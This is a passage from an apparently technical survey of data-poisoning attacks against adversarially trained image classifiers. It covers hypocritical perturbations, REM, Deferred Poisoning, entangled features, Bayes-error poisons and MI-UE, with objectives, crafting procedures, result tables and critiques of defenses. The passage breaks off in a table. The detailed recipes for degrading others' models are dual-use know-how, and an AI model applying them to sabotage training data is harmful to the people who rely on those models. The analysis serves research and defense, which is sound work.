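The poison also works on networks other than the ResNet-18 used to generate it. Tao and colleagues trained five others on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images and attacked them with 20-step PGD. All five lost between 12 and 14 points of robust accuracy and gained clean accuracy. The robust accuracy of DenseNet-121, which largely resists REM's attack on clean accuracy, fell from 49.92% to 37.58%. The attack only requires that networks tend to use the same brittle patterns, so the attacker doesn't need to find noise that replaces the image content for every network.

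To check that the poisoned model relies on such patterns, Tao and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with random target classes. A new network trained on the relabelled images had an accuracy of 27.46% on ordinary test images when the model used to perturb the training images came from adversarial training on clean data, and 56.77% when it came from adversarial training on the poison. Random targets can add some robust information, but this applies to both cases and can't easily explain the 29-point difference.

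Standard training on the poisoned images gives a clean accuracy of 75.92%, compared with 94.23% on clean data. The Gaussian model does not predict this loss, since strengthening useful features should not reduce a standard learner's accuracy. The loss is also small compared with those other poisons cause.

Hypocritical perturbations are better suited to sabotage than to protecting personal photographs, because a company that trains adversarially on the perturbed photographs gets a better classifier than it would from the originals.

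### REM has the same effect

Fu and colleagues designed REM to lower clean accuracy and did not measure robust accuracy. Because REM's crafting model is also adversarially trained, Tao and colleagues ran its published code and tested the noise with both radii at 8/255. They added REM's averaging over image transformations to their own attack to make the comparison fair.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20 PGD steps) | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
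|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.17% | 50.63% | 46.99% |
| REM | 85.63% | 35.40% | 33.09% |
| Hypocritical poison with averaging | 87.60% | 34.89% | 32.79% |

REM is also a stability attack when the training radius is large enough to protect clean accuracy. If a learner raises the radius from 4/255 to 8/255 to recover the clean accuracy lost to REM, the poison still makes the model less robust.

The clear advantage of hypocritical perturbations over REM is speed. Tao and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 in 36 minutes, compared with 1,351 minutes for REM. Nearly all of the difference comes from training the crafting model, which takes 18.5 minutes for hypocritical perturbations and almost 21 hours for REM. Tao and colleagues also call their method more effective, but the difference under AutoAttack is 0.3 points, about the same as the variation between runs, and REM does slightly more damage under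 two of the other test-time attacks they tried.

### Why the crafting model should be slightly robust

Tao and colleagues crafted poisons using models adversarially trained at several radii. Poisons from the model trained at 2/255, a quarter of the poison radius, reduced robust accuracy the most. Their 2021 attacks used a standardly trained model, which is much less effective here.

The idea came from the Gaussian model, where the fragile classifier serves as the crafting model. This classifier has almost no accuracy under an attack of 0.02, but it is still right about 93% of the time under an attack of 0.01, which cancels the weak features without reversing them. A real network trained in the standard way lacks even this much robustness, so Tao and colleagues looked for a network that has it.

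The shrinkage rule suggests why it works best to train the crafting model at an intermediate radius. With equal radii, a strengthened feature ends up with a weight equal to its original mean. A standard model uses some features so faint that this weight is close to zero, so strengthening them achieves little. A crafting model trained at 8/255 mostly uses features that survive an attack of that size, so a learner that relies on them more heavily loses no robustness. The attacker needs features strong enough to matter to the learner but weak enough for an 8/255 attack to reverse, and a model trained at 2/255 probably uses many of them.

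This may also explain why poisons from adversarially trained crafting models did not work well in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. Tao and colleagues attribute the failure to the direction of the perturbation, which moved images away from their own class.

### What a learner would notice

Tao and colleagues warn that people might deploy the model because of its higher clean accuracy. But people who train a model to be robust usually test its robustness. They could detect the 13-point drop by running PGD on a few hundred clean images, provided they know what robust accuracy to expect from training on clean data.

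As with ADVIN, the damage is much harder to detect if the learner's validation images are poisoned too. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024) studied this case in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* by poisoning both the training and the test images. Adversarially trained networks are normally much more accurate under attack on their training images than on new ones, and this gap is a familiar sign of overfitting. Hypocritical perturbations, REM and error-minimizing noise all narrowed the gap, with a poison radius of 8/255 and a training radius of 4/255. On CIFAR-100, increasing the radius of the hypocritical poison lowered robust accuracy on clean test images and narrowed the gap on poisoned ones, so a learner with only poisoned validation images would see less sign of overfitting as the damage grew.

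### Training with a larger radius

The learner can counter a stability attack by enlarging the training radius. As mentioned earlier, a training radius of $2\varepsilon$ is enough when the poison and the test-time attack both have radius $\varepsilon$. Tao and colleagues prove this by splitting a perturbation of size $2\varepsilon$ into two steps. The first removes the poison $p$, and the second is any test-time attack $\delta$ on the clean image:

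$$\max_{\|\xi\|_\infty \le 2\varepsilon} L(f(x+p+\xi), y) \;\ge\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+p-p+\delta), y) \;=\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y)$$

The loss the learner minimizes is therefore at least as high as the worst-case loss on the clean image. In the earlier example of a red value moved from 120 to 128, a training radius of 16 covers 112 to 144, which includes every value a test-time attacker can reach.

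A smaller radius can also be enough. In the Gaussian model, the poisoned weak features have mean $\eta + \varepsilon$, so training with radius $\varepsilon + \eta$ reduces that mean to exactly zero. With the numbers used above, this radius is 0.03 instead of 0.04. Tao and colleagues prove that any smaller radius leaves some weight on every weak feature, but if the radius is only slightly smaller, the weights are too small to do much harm. By the accuracy formula, the classifier's robust accuracy is about 0.1% after training at 0.02, 12% at 0.025, 98% at 0.029 and 99.8% at 0.03.

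On CIFAR-10, a training radius of 14/255 worked best:

| Training data | Learner's method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Adversarial training, 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Hypocritical poison | Adversarial training, 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
| Hypocritical poison | Adversarial training, 8/255, with blurred images | 83.95% | 40.07% |
| Hypocritical poison | Adversarial training, 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |
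| Hypocritical poison | TRADES, 12/255 | 79.63% | 47.83% |
| Hypocritical poison | MART, 14/255 | 77.29% | 47.67% |

Raising the training radius from 8/255 to 14/255 on the same poison lowers clean accuracy by eight points. Compared with training on clean data, which is the fairer comparison, the learner at 14/255 loses only about two points of clean accuracy and gains slightly in robustness. Adding random noise, cutting out random patches and applying stronger data augmentation all help much less than the larger radius.

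The defense has drawbacks that this table doesn't show. The learner must run adversarial training several times to find the right radius. Choosing among the resulting models also requires clean images, because robust accuracy on poisoned images is misleading. Tao and colleagues add that training with a large radius is harder and may need more data.

The larger radius also greatly reduces clean accuracy if the data are not poisoned. In the experiments described earlier, training at 16/255 on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 gave a clean accuracy of 60% to 68%, compared with the 80.00% that Tao and colleagues obtained at 14/255 on poisoned data. The radii and training settings differ, but the Gaussian model predicts a gap in this direction because the poison strengthens every feature, so poisoned images can withstand more shrinkage than clean ones. A learner who doesn't know whether the data are poisoned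 has to weigh a loss of about 12 points of robust accuracy against a possibly larger loss of clean accuracy.

### The Deferred Poisoning Attack

Other researchers have tried to lower robustness without drawing attention to it. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) treats "robustness attacks" as a separate category and lists two that preserve performance on clean data. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024; revised version at AAAI 2026) proposes another, the Deferred Poisoning Attack (DPA), which is aimed mainly at models that undergo standard training. These models already have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255, but DPA makes them vulnerable to much smaller input changes, including random noise.

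The attack targets the curvature of the loss. At an image that the model classifies well, the loss is low and its gradient is close to zero. How quickly the loss rises as the image changes then depends on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of pixel values. A small step of length $h$ along a unit vector $v$ changes the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}h^2\, v^\top H v$. When the curvature is high, the loss can be low at the image but high very close to it.

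He and colleagues combine low loss and high curvature in one objective:

$$\min_{\theta,\; \|p\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_p} \; L(f_\theta(x), y) + L(f_\theta(x+p), y) - \mathrm{tr}(H^\top H)$$

The first two terms keep the crafting model accurate on both the clean and the poisoned image. The last term is the sum of the squared entries of the Hessian $H$, computed at the poisoned image, and its minus sign means that higher curvature lowers the objective. The attacker alternates between training the crafting model on both versions of the images and adjusting the perturbations to lower the loss and raise the curvature.

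For a CIFAR-10 image, the Hessian has more than nine million entries and takes about eight seconds to compute. He et al. instead multiply the Hessian by a unit vector, which takes about 0.008 seconds, and maximize the squared length of the product. This squared length never exceeds the full sum, so increasing it raises a lower bound on the curvature term. Poisoning all of CIFAR-10 takes about four hours.

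The objective finds images at which the crafting model's loss is sharply curved. He et al. expect a new model trained on those images to have a sharply curved loss around clean images too, but they do not prove this, so the evidence for the attack comes from experiments.

They use a poison radius of only 3/255 and compute the noise with a VGG-16. To measure robustness, they find the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify each image, then average its size relative to the image. Lower values mean a more vulnerable model. The table gives this measure in percent for PGD and for DeepFool, an attack designed to find small perturbations. Each cell lists the result for clean data first, then for the poison.

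| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Smallest perturbation, PGD | Smallest perturbation, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 72% → 72% | 0.50 → 0.42 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 89% → 75% | 0.94 → 0.50 | 1.19 → 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81% → 76% | 1.01 → 0.57 | 1.24 → 0.39 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94% → 89% | 1.73 → 1.03 | 2.57 → 1.24 |

The poison greatly reduces robustness. When He and colleagues used PGD to change each pixel value in CIFAR-10 test images by at most one level, the VGG-16 was 71% accurate after training on clean data and 21% accurate after training on the poison. Gaussian noise, which requires no attacker, lowered the clean-trained network's accuracy from 89% to 80% and the poisoned network's from 75% to 45%.

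The claim that the attack hides its damage is less convincing. He et al. describe the clean accuracies as almost the same, but this is true only on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls from 89% to 75%, which is easy to notice. Their ResNet-18 also reaches only 81% on clean CIFAR-10 images, while other researchers get about 94% with standard training, so a five-point loss might look different with a better-trained network.

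Poisoning fewer images hides the attack better. When He and colleagues poisoned 60% of CIFAR-10, the smallest PGD perturbation that fooled the VGG-16 still fell from 0.94 to 0.65, but clean accuracy dropped only three points, to 86%. A learner could easily mistake that drop for ordinary variation between datasets.

He and colleagues did test adversarially trained models. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

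| Training data | Learner's method | Clean accuracy | Smallest perturbation, PGD | Smallest perturbation, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Standard training | 81% | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| DPA | Standard training | 76% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| DPA | Adversarial training with PGD | 79% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| DPA | TRADES | 78% | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| DPA | Training that lowers the curvature | 71% | 1.31 | 1.54 |

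Adversarial training recovered about half of the lost robustness, and He and colleagues conclude that it does not fully defend against DPA. Their defense, which directly penalizes curvature with respect to the image, restored more robustness than adversarial training but lowered clean accuracy by five points compared with no defense.

The experiment has no comparison with adversarial training on clean data, so it doesn't measure how much DPA harms an adversarially trained model. The adversarially trained model was less robust than a standard model trained on clean images, which is suspicious. The poison may be very effective, or the adversarial training may have been weak, and He and colleagues don't state the training radius. The argument behind the $2\varepsilon$ result also applies here. If the poison radius is 3/255, a learner who trains at 8/255 also trains against every perturbation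 of up to 5/255 around the clean images, which is five times the change that was enough to mislead the standard models.

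## Poisons that lower clean accuracy when the two radii are equal

When the two radii are equal, the 2021 theorem of Tao and colleagues gives clean accuracy some protection, and most poisons hardly lower it.

Two attacks considerably lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 when both radii are 8/255. Entangled features (EntF), which Wen and colleagues published in 2023, makes the classes harder to tell apart and lowers clean accuracy by 13 points. Mutual Information Unlearnable Examples (MI-UE), a 2026 attack by Zhu and colleagues, lowers it by almost 15 points, even though it makes the classes easier to tell apart.

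### Entangled features

An attacker who controls the labels can label some photographs of dogs "dog" and very similar ones "cat", so that a classifier can't learn much from either. Wen and colleagues try to create a similar contradiction with correct labels, by perturbing images of different classes until a network represents them alike.

The last layer of a network computes the class scores from the output of the layer before it. Call this output the feature vector $g(x)$. The attacker averages the feature vectors of all clean images in class $c$ to get the centroid of the class:

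$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x \in X_c} g(x)$$

The main version, EntF-push, moves each image as far as possible from the centroid of its own class $y$:

$$\max_{\|p\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_p} \; \|g(x+p) - \mu_y\|_2$$

Another version, EntF-pull, moves it toward the centroid of the nearest other class $y'$:

$$\min_{\|p\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_p} \; \|g(x+p) - \mu_{y'}\|_2$$

The code that Wen, Zhao and colleagues released adversarially trains a crafting model at 4/255, computes the centroids and then perturbs the images. Wen's doctoral thesis, *(Un)Trustworthy Data in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), adds that the attacker runs 300 PGD steps of 0.4 levels each.

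With both radii at 8/255, EntF-push lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.88% to 71.57%, and EntF-pull lowered it to 72.99%. None of the earlier attacks that Wen tested in this setting lowered accuracy below 83%. When Wen reversed EntF-push, moving images toward their own centroids, accuracy rose to 88.72%.

The feature vectors account for only part of this effect. Wen also made an ordinary untargeted adversarial poison with the same crafting model, simply raising its classification loss:

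| Dataset | Clean data | Untargeted adversarial poison | EntF-push |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.88% | 72.86% | 71.57% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.50% | 50.45% | 47.29% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 51.95% | 45.47% | 41.32% |

On CIFAR-10 the simpler poison is almost as strong. Most of the damage there seems to come from using a robust crafting model rather than from choosing a fixed target class. ADVIN, which uses fixed targets, left the learner with 86.76% clean accuracy at equal radii.

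### Why the learner's perturbations make EntF worse

Adversarial training removes most poisons because removing them raises the loss. EntF already makes images harder to classify, so removing it would lower the loss. If the attacker makes a cat harder to classify by lowering a pixel's red value from 120 to 112, the learner lowers it further, to 104, and ends up training on an image that differs from the clean one by 16 levels. In the linear model used earlier, the attacker's and the learner's perturbations together can lower the score for the right label by as much as

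$$(\varepsilon_p + \varepsilon_t)\,\|w\|_1$$

Fixed targets like ADVIN's work against the attacker, because the added features predict the label and the learner gains by removing them. EntF moves different images of the same class, such as cats, in different directions, so its noise doesn't predict the label.

If this explanation is right, training on EntF should resemble training on clean data with a larger radius. Wen's results for several pairs of radii make it possible to check:

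| Poison radius | Training radius 4/255 | Training radius 8/255 | Training radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 90.31% | 84.88% | 73.78% |
| 4/255 | 84.37% | 79.25% | 69.35% |
| 8/255 | 75.39% | 71.57% | 63.73% |
| 16/255 | 50.27% | 60.29% | 53.03% |

When the poison and training radii were both 4/255, accuracy was 84.37%, almost the same as the 84.88% from training on clean data at 8/255. When both were 8/255, it was 71.57%, compared with 73.78% for clean data at 16/255. This pattern does not hold when the poison radius is much larger than the training radius. A poison radius of 16/255 with a training radius of 4/255 gave only 50.27%, so large noise must also lower accuracy in some other way.

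The table also shows that a larger training radius doesn't help against EntF. When EntF's radius is 8/255, raising the training radius to 16/255 lowers clean accuracy by another eight points. By contrast, raising the training radius from 8/255 to 14/255 restored the robustness that hypocritical perturbations had removed.

### Is it like losing 83% of the data?

Wen and colleagues equate the 13-point drop with discarding 83% of the training images. This is about right for adversarial training, since a model trained that way on an unpoisoned 20% of CIFAR-10 reached 73.23% accuracy in their experiments.

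EntF images still contain most of the information needed for standard training, but an adversarially trained network fails to use it. Zhu and colleagues trained a network on EntF images in the standard way and measured a clean accuracy of 91.96%, compared with 94.45% for clean images. When Huang and colleagues used standard training on only a clean 20% of the data, accuracy was 84.30%.

Poisons crafted with a robust model are probably weaker against standard training because that model responds mainly to robust features. The attacker therefore changes those features and leaves intact many brittle patterns that standard training can use. Wen found that increasing the crafting model's training radius made the poison stronger against adversarial training and weaker against standard training. Any radius from 2/255 to 8/255 worked well against an adversarially trained learner.

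In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, EntF lowered clean accuracy by 10.6 points at a training radius of 2/255, 11.8 points at 4/255 and 9.4 points at 8/255. Only standard training avoided most of this loss. These measurements don't support the paper's claim that EntF is also ineffective against small training radii.

The 9.4-point drop at 8/255 is smaller than Wen's 13.3-point drop. The two groups lowered the learning rate at different times during training, which may explain some of the difference.

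### Partial poisoning, other networks and defenses

In a dataset that mixes clean and poisoned images, EntF can lower clean accuracy slightly more than removing the poisoned images would. When Wen poisoned 20% of CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached 81.41% with the poisoned images and 83.66% without them. With 60% poisoned, the figures were 75.84% and 79.16%. With 80% poisoned, leaving the images out made no difference.

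EntF transfers better between networks than REM does. An EntF poison made with a ResNet-18 lowered the accuracy of four other networks by 11 to 14 points. DenseNet-121's accuracy fell from 87.22% to 74.35%, whereas REM had almost no effect on it. As with hypocritical perturbations, this is probably because different networks tend to use similar features.

Wen tried to repair the training data in several ways. Adversarial training combined with random noise, JPEG compression, greyscale conversion or one of three kinds of data augmentation gave a clean accuracy between 68.67% and 71.88%. Removing images that lay close to images of another class in feature space gave at most 72.43%. A learner who knew the exact poisoning method and pulled each image back toward its class centroid reached 75.32%, still almost ten points below the result for clean data. This learner had to compute the centroids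 with a poisoned model. The repair might work better with a good clean model, but a learner who had one would hardly need the poisoned data.

### The hybrid attack

A learner who suspects EntF can simply use standard training, at least if robustness doesn't matter. Wen therefore combined several crafting models in one objective:

$$\max_{\|p\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_p} \; \|g_0(x+p)-\mu_{y,0}\|_2 + \sum_i \lambda_i \, \|g_i(x+p)-\mu_{y,i}\|_2$$

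Here $g_0$ gives the feature vectors of a standard model, and the other $g_i$ give those of models adversarially trained at 2/255 and 4/255. Each model has its own centroids, and the weights $\lambda_i$ balance the terms. The attacker must fit all the changes within the same poison radius of 8/255.

| Training radius | Clean data | Hybrid attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 94.59% | 11.89% |
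| 4/255 | 90.31% | 76.55% |
| 8/255 | 84.88% | 74.30% |
| 16/255 | 73.78% | 65.75% |

The hybrid is about three points weaker than EntF at 8/255, but the learner can't avoid it by using standard training. The best of these four options gives the learner 76.55% accuracy, 18 points less than standard training on clean data. Averaging two separately computed perturbations, one from a standard model and one from a robust model, was less effective and left the learner with 82.30%.

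### Bayes-error poisons

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, also blur the boundaries between classes. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \max_c \, p(y=c \mid x)\right]$$

If half of all images that look exactly like $x$ are cats and the other half are dogs, every classifier will be wrong on half of them.

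Nobody knows these probabilities for real photographs, so Zhang and colleagues estimate them from nearby training images. For each poisoned image $x'_i$, they calculate how much of the total similarity to other images comes from class $c$:

$$\hat{p}(c \mid x'_i) = \frac{\sum_{j \ne i} [y_j = c]\; s(x'_j, x'_i)}{\sum_{k \ne i} s(x'_k, x'_i)}$$

The bracket is 1 if image $j$ belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise. The similarity $s$ decreases as the distance between the images' feature vectors in a ResNet-18 increases. The attacker uses projected gradient ascent to raise the estimated Bayes error, with a poison radius of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, this raised the estimate from 5.7% to 24.5%.

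The word "provably" in the title refers to a proof that gradient ascent with small enough steps never lowers this estimate. This is much weaker than proving that nobody can learn from the images. The estimate depends on one network's feature vectors, and the true Bayes error must remain low because people can still recognize the animals in the poisoned photographs. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that unlearnable examples in general keep their visual features, so models will always have some way to learn from them.

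The Bayes error of poisoned images also doesn't limit accuracy on clean ones. Standard training on the poison gave 28.12% clean accuracy, far below the roughly 75% that a Bayes error of 24.5% would allow. Most of that damage must come from a difference between the poisoned and clean images rather than overlap between the classes.

The most unusual result is that adding poisoned images to clean ones can lower accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues poisoned half of CIFAR-10, standard training on the full set reached 69.68% accuracy, compared with 91.16% on the clean half alone. Adding images with Huang and colleagues' error-minimizing noise instead raised accuracy slightly, to 92.51%. Zhang and colleagues' poison would therefore be useful to a saboteur who controls only part of a dataset, though a learner who can identify the poisoned half will leave it out.

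Under adversarial training, the poison gave 74.5% accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues describe as 21.5% lower than training on the original images. The comparison is with standard training, which reached 95.12% on clean data. It therefore counts the cost of adversarial training as damage from the poison. (The difference between these two figures is 20.6 points, or 21.7% of the clean accuracy, so the quoted number appears to be a relative drop.)

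Zhang and colleagues don't state the training radius for this experiment, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy loss the poison caused. In Wen's experiments, adversarial training on clean data gave 84.88% accuracy at 8/255 and 90.31% at 4/255. Compared with those results, the poison lowered accuracy by about 10 points if the training radius was 8/255 and about 16 if it was 4/255. EntF lowered it by 13 and 15 points at the same radii, so there is no good evidence that the newer poison is stronger against adversarial training.

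### MI-UE and mutual information

Zhu and colleagues offer a different explanation of why poisons work, based on mutual information. Let $Z$ be the feature vector of a clean image and $Z'$ the feature vector of its poisoned copy, both from a network trained on the poison. The mutual information $I(Z,Z')$ measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and is zero if they are independent. If a poison makes it small, what the network learns from poisoned images should be of little use on clean ones.

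Their measurements under standard training fit this idea fairly well. The estimated mutual information was 0.71 for clean data, 0.67 after adding random noise, and between 0.56 and 0.64 for eight existing poisons. Poisons that caused a larger drop in mutual information usually caused a larger drop in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

Mutual information is hard to estimate in high dimensions and even harder to optimize directly. Zhu and colleagues therefore derive an upper bound that depends on how widely each class's feature vectors are spread.

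Within a class $y$, the mutual information equals the entropy of $Z'$ minus the entropy that remains once $Z$ is known. Entropy here measures how spread out a distribution is. For a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions with covariance matrix $\Sigma_y$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left((2\pi e)^d \det \Sigma_y\right)$$

The determinant $\det \Sigma_y$ is small when the feature vectors of the class lie close together.

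The theorem assumes that the poisoned feature vectors of each class are nearly Gaussian, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of at most $\epsilon$ from some Gaussian. The true entropy then exceeds the Gaussian one by at most $C_y\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $C_y$ depends on the highest and lowest values of the probability density. Averaging over the classes gives

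$$I(Z,Z') \;\le\; \tfrac{d}{2}\log(2\pi e) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_y \log\det\Sigma_y - H(Z' \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}_y\, C_y\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

The published theorem has a plus sign before $H(Z' \mid Z)$, but the proof leads to a minus sign.

Zhu and colleagues defend the Gaussian assumption by pointing out that normalization layers in modern networks tend to give feature vectors a covariance similar to that of a Gaussian. They add that the method doesn't need exact Gaussians. But $C_y$ can be very large in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the bound then gives little information even if $\epsilon$ is small.

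A more basic problem is that Zhu and colleagues treat $H(Z' \mid Z)$ as a constant for a given poisoning method, but it changes when the attacker changes the poison. Suppose the attacker moves every feature vector halfway toward its class mean. This lowers both $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma_y$ and $H(Z' \mid Z)$ by $d\log 2$, so the mutual information stays the same. Making a class more compact therefore doesn't always reduce mutual information.

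A second theorem gives an upper limit on the error on clean images, and this limit rises as mutual information falls. A higher limit doesn't guarantee more errors, so although the two theorems together suggest an objective worth trying, the evidence that it works comes from experiments.

### The loss and the procedure

MI-UE makes the feature vectors within each class point in nearly the same direction. Let $s_{jk}$ be the cosine similarity between the feature vectors of poisoned images $j$ and $k$, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The main part of the loss for image $j$ is

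$$\log\left(1 + \frac{\sum_{k:\, y_k \ne y_j} e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}{\sum_{k:\, y_k = y_j} e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}\right)$$

with $\tau = 0.1$. The sums run over the other images in a batch. In a typical CIFAR-10 batch, there are about nine images of other classes for every image of the same class. If all the similarities are 0.5, the fraction is 9 and the loss is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. If the similarity is 0.9 within the class and 0.1 between classes, the fraction is $9e^{1}/e^{9}$, and the loss is only 0.003.

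The numerator keeps the classes apart. Without it, the attacker could lower the loss by making the network produce the same features for all images, whatever their class. Zhu and colleagues also add a small penalty on the ordinary distance between feature vectors. Leaving out this penalty changed a standard learner's accuracy only from 9.95% to 10.09%, while leaving out the similarity term raised the accuracy to 51.65%.

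The attacker alternates between two minimizations, much as Huang and colleagues do, but with a different loss for each:

$$\min_{p} \; L_{\text{MI}}(x+p, y; \theta^*(p)) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(p) = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{CE}}(x+p, y; \theta)$$

The crafting model, a ResNet-18, trains on the current poisoned images with the usual classification loss $L_{\text{CE}}$. The attacker then holds the model fixed and runs ten PGD steps of 0.2 levels each on the noise to lower the similarity loss $L_{\text{MI}}$. Repeating this for 100 rounds takes about 3.6 hours on one GPU.

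Neither step simulates a learner that uses adversarial training. MI-UE may still survive such training partly because the attacker keeps the noise from one round to the next, so each image receives far more PGD steps in total than in many earlier attacks.

### Results for MI-UE

Zhu and colleagues tested MI-UE and EntF on CIFAR-10 with a poison radius of 8/255:

| Training radius | Clean data | EntF | MI-UE |
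|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 94.45% | 91.96% | 9.95% |
| 2/255 | 91.95% | 81.38% | 17.39% |
| 4/255 | 89.77% | 77.95% | 31.79% |
| 6/255 | 87.54% | 76.84% | 45.55% |
| 8/255 | 85.10% | 75.72% | 70.56% |

At a radius of 6/255, where REM and SEM have lost most of their effect, MI-UE lowers clean accuracy by 42 points. At 8/255 it still lowers accuracy by 14.5 points. Unlike the hybrid version of EntF, MI-UE uses a single crafting model to work against both standard and adversarial training.

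Accuracy rises by 25 points between the last two rows, and no larger training radius was tested. A learner who trained at 10/255 or 12/255 might recover more, with a modest loss of accuracy on clean data. Wen's tests at 16/255 suggest that this is much less likely to work against EntF. Strong JPEG compression removes most of MI-UE's effect without adversarial training, so it is an easier option for a learner who doesn't need robustness.

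Mutual information explains the results less well under adversarial training. At 8/255, random noise reduced it by 0.052, error-minimizing noise by 0.073 and MI-UE by 0.092. The reduction from error-minimizing noise is about halfway between the other two, but it lowered accuracy by only half a point, compared with 14.5 points for MI-UE. Either the relationship between mutual information and accuracy is very uneven, or something else causes most of the accuracy loss.

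Zhu and colleagues also perturbed a single class, as people might do with their own photographs. When they changed only the airplanes in CIFAR-10, a standard network recognized none of the clean test airplanes but 95.1% of the other test images. They did not repeat this experiment with adversarial training.

### Can the learner fit the poisoned data?

Neither attack contradicts the theorem. For the training images, the theorem means that a model's accuracy on the clean originals is at least as high as its robust training accuracy, which is the share of poisoned images it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation.

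Clean test accuracy can still be about 71% for two reasons. The learner may fail to fit the poisoned images, in which case robust training accuracy is low and the theorem guarantees little. Or it may fit them and classify the originals correctly, but fail on new images.

For EntF, the evidence favours a failure to fit. The theorem and a similar argument together limit how hard a poison can make the learner's task. Write $R_{\text{adv}}^{\,r}$ for the adversarial risk with radius $r$. For equal radii,

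$$R_{\text{nat}}(f,\mathcal{D}) \;\le\; R_{\text{adv}}^{\,\varepsilon_t}(f,\hat{\mathcal{D}}) \;\le\; R_{\text{adv}}^{\,\varepsilon_t+\varepsilon_p}(f,\mathcal{D})$$

The left half is the theorem, and the right half holds because any image within $\varepsilon_t$ of the poisoned copy is within $\varepsilon_t+\varepsilon_p$ of the clean one. When both radii are 8/255, fitting the poisoned data is therefore no harder than fitting clean data at 16/255. EntF seems to come close to this limit, since the learner's accuracy was only two points lower than with clean data at 16/255.

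Wen also plotted the adversarial risk during training and concluded that the learner can't minimize it on the poisoned data. The high risk makes the proof's guarantee weak, but the inequality still holds. The proof doesn't assume that the risk becomes low, although Wen describes this result as breaking one of its assumptions.

When a standard learner trains on ordinary poisons, its test accuracy often rises for a few epochs and then collapses as the network comes to rely on the noise. With EntF, Wen found that clean test accuracy rose steadily under ordinary adversarial training, TRADES and MART, and levelled off below the result for clean data. This also suggests that the network was not fitting the poison at the expense of new images, because accuracy would then probably have declined late in training. Wen's pictures of overlapping classes are weaker evidence, because they show feature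 vectors that the attacker had deliberately made overlap in a crafting model.

Today's networks fail to fit the poisoned photographs, but a classifier with low adversarial risk is possible in principle. A person can label the photographs correctly, and probably still could after another change of 8 levels.

MI-UE needs a different explanation, because its images are very easy to fit without adversarial training. A linear classifier fitted 99.91% of them, compared with 47.99% of clean images. Under standard training, the network can learn the noise and ignore the rest of each image.

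Something similar probably happens at a training radius of 6/255, where the theorem doesn't apply. In the linear model, noise with a radius of 8/255 remains useful at this training radius if its effect on the score is more than three quarters of the largest possible. MI-UE's noise may meet this condition while REM's and SEM's noise does not. The learner would then fit the poisoned images by using noise that clean images lack. This account also predicts the sharp recovery at 8/255, where the learner can cancel the noise completely.

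The theorem doesn't explain why MI-UE still lowers clean accuracy by 14.5 points at 8/255. The noise might leave the network with poor features early in training, so that it never reaches a low adversarial risk. The network might instead memorize the poisoned images without learning enough about their classes. Or PGD might miss the perturbations that would remove the noise. The learner would then overestimate its robust training accuracy, and the theorem would guarantee nothing based on that estimate.

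Zhu and colleagues plot training and test accuracy for each training radius, but they use the curves to compare attacks and don't discuss these possibilities. The model's accuracy on the clean originals of its training images would help distinguish them. If the network can't fit the poison, this accuracy should be close to the 70.56% on test images. If the network has memorized the training set, it should be much higher. If this accuracy is lower than the robust training accuracy the learner measured with PGD, PGD has missed the worst perturbations.

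## Poisons that fall outside the ℓ∞ ball

EntF and MI-UE change each pixel value by at most 8 levels, the kind of change the learner trains against. An attacker can also alter the image in other ways, such as blurring it or changing a single pixel by a large amount. The clean image may then lie outside the learner's ball, in which case the theorem of Tao and colleagues does not apply.

### One white pixel

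Suppose an attacker turns one black pixel of a CIFAR-10 photograph white. The pixel's red, green and blue values rise from 0 to 255, and the other 3,069 values stay the same. Most people would overlook the change, but its ℓ∞ size is 255/255, the largest possible. A learner with a training radius of 8/255 can darken the pixel only to 247, which is still almost white. To reach the clean image, the learner would need a radius of 255/255, and a ball that large contains every possible image.

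The same change is unremarkable in ℓ2 terms. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, its ℓ2 size is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. Ordinary noise that moves all 3,072 values by 8 levels has an ℓ2 size of

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$$

The white pixel and the ordinary noise are therefore almost the same size in ℓ2 norm, but the pixel is 32 times as large in ℓ∞ norm.

Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, measured how far several poisons move the average CIFAR-10 image:

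| Poison | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
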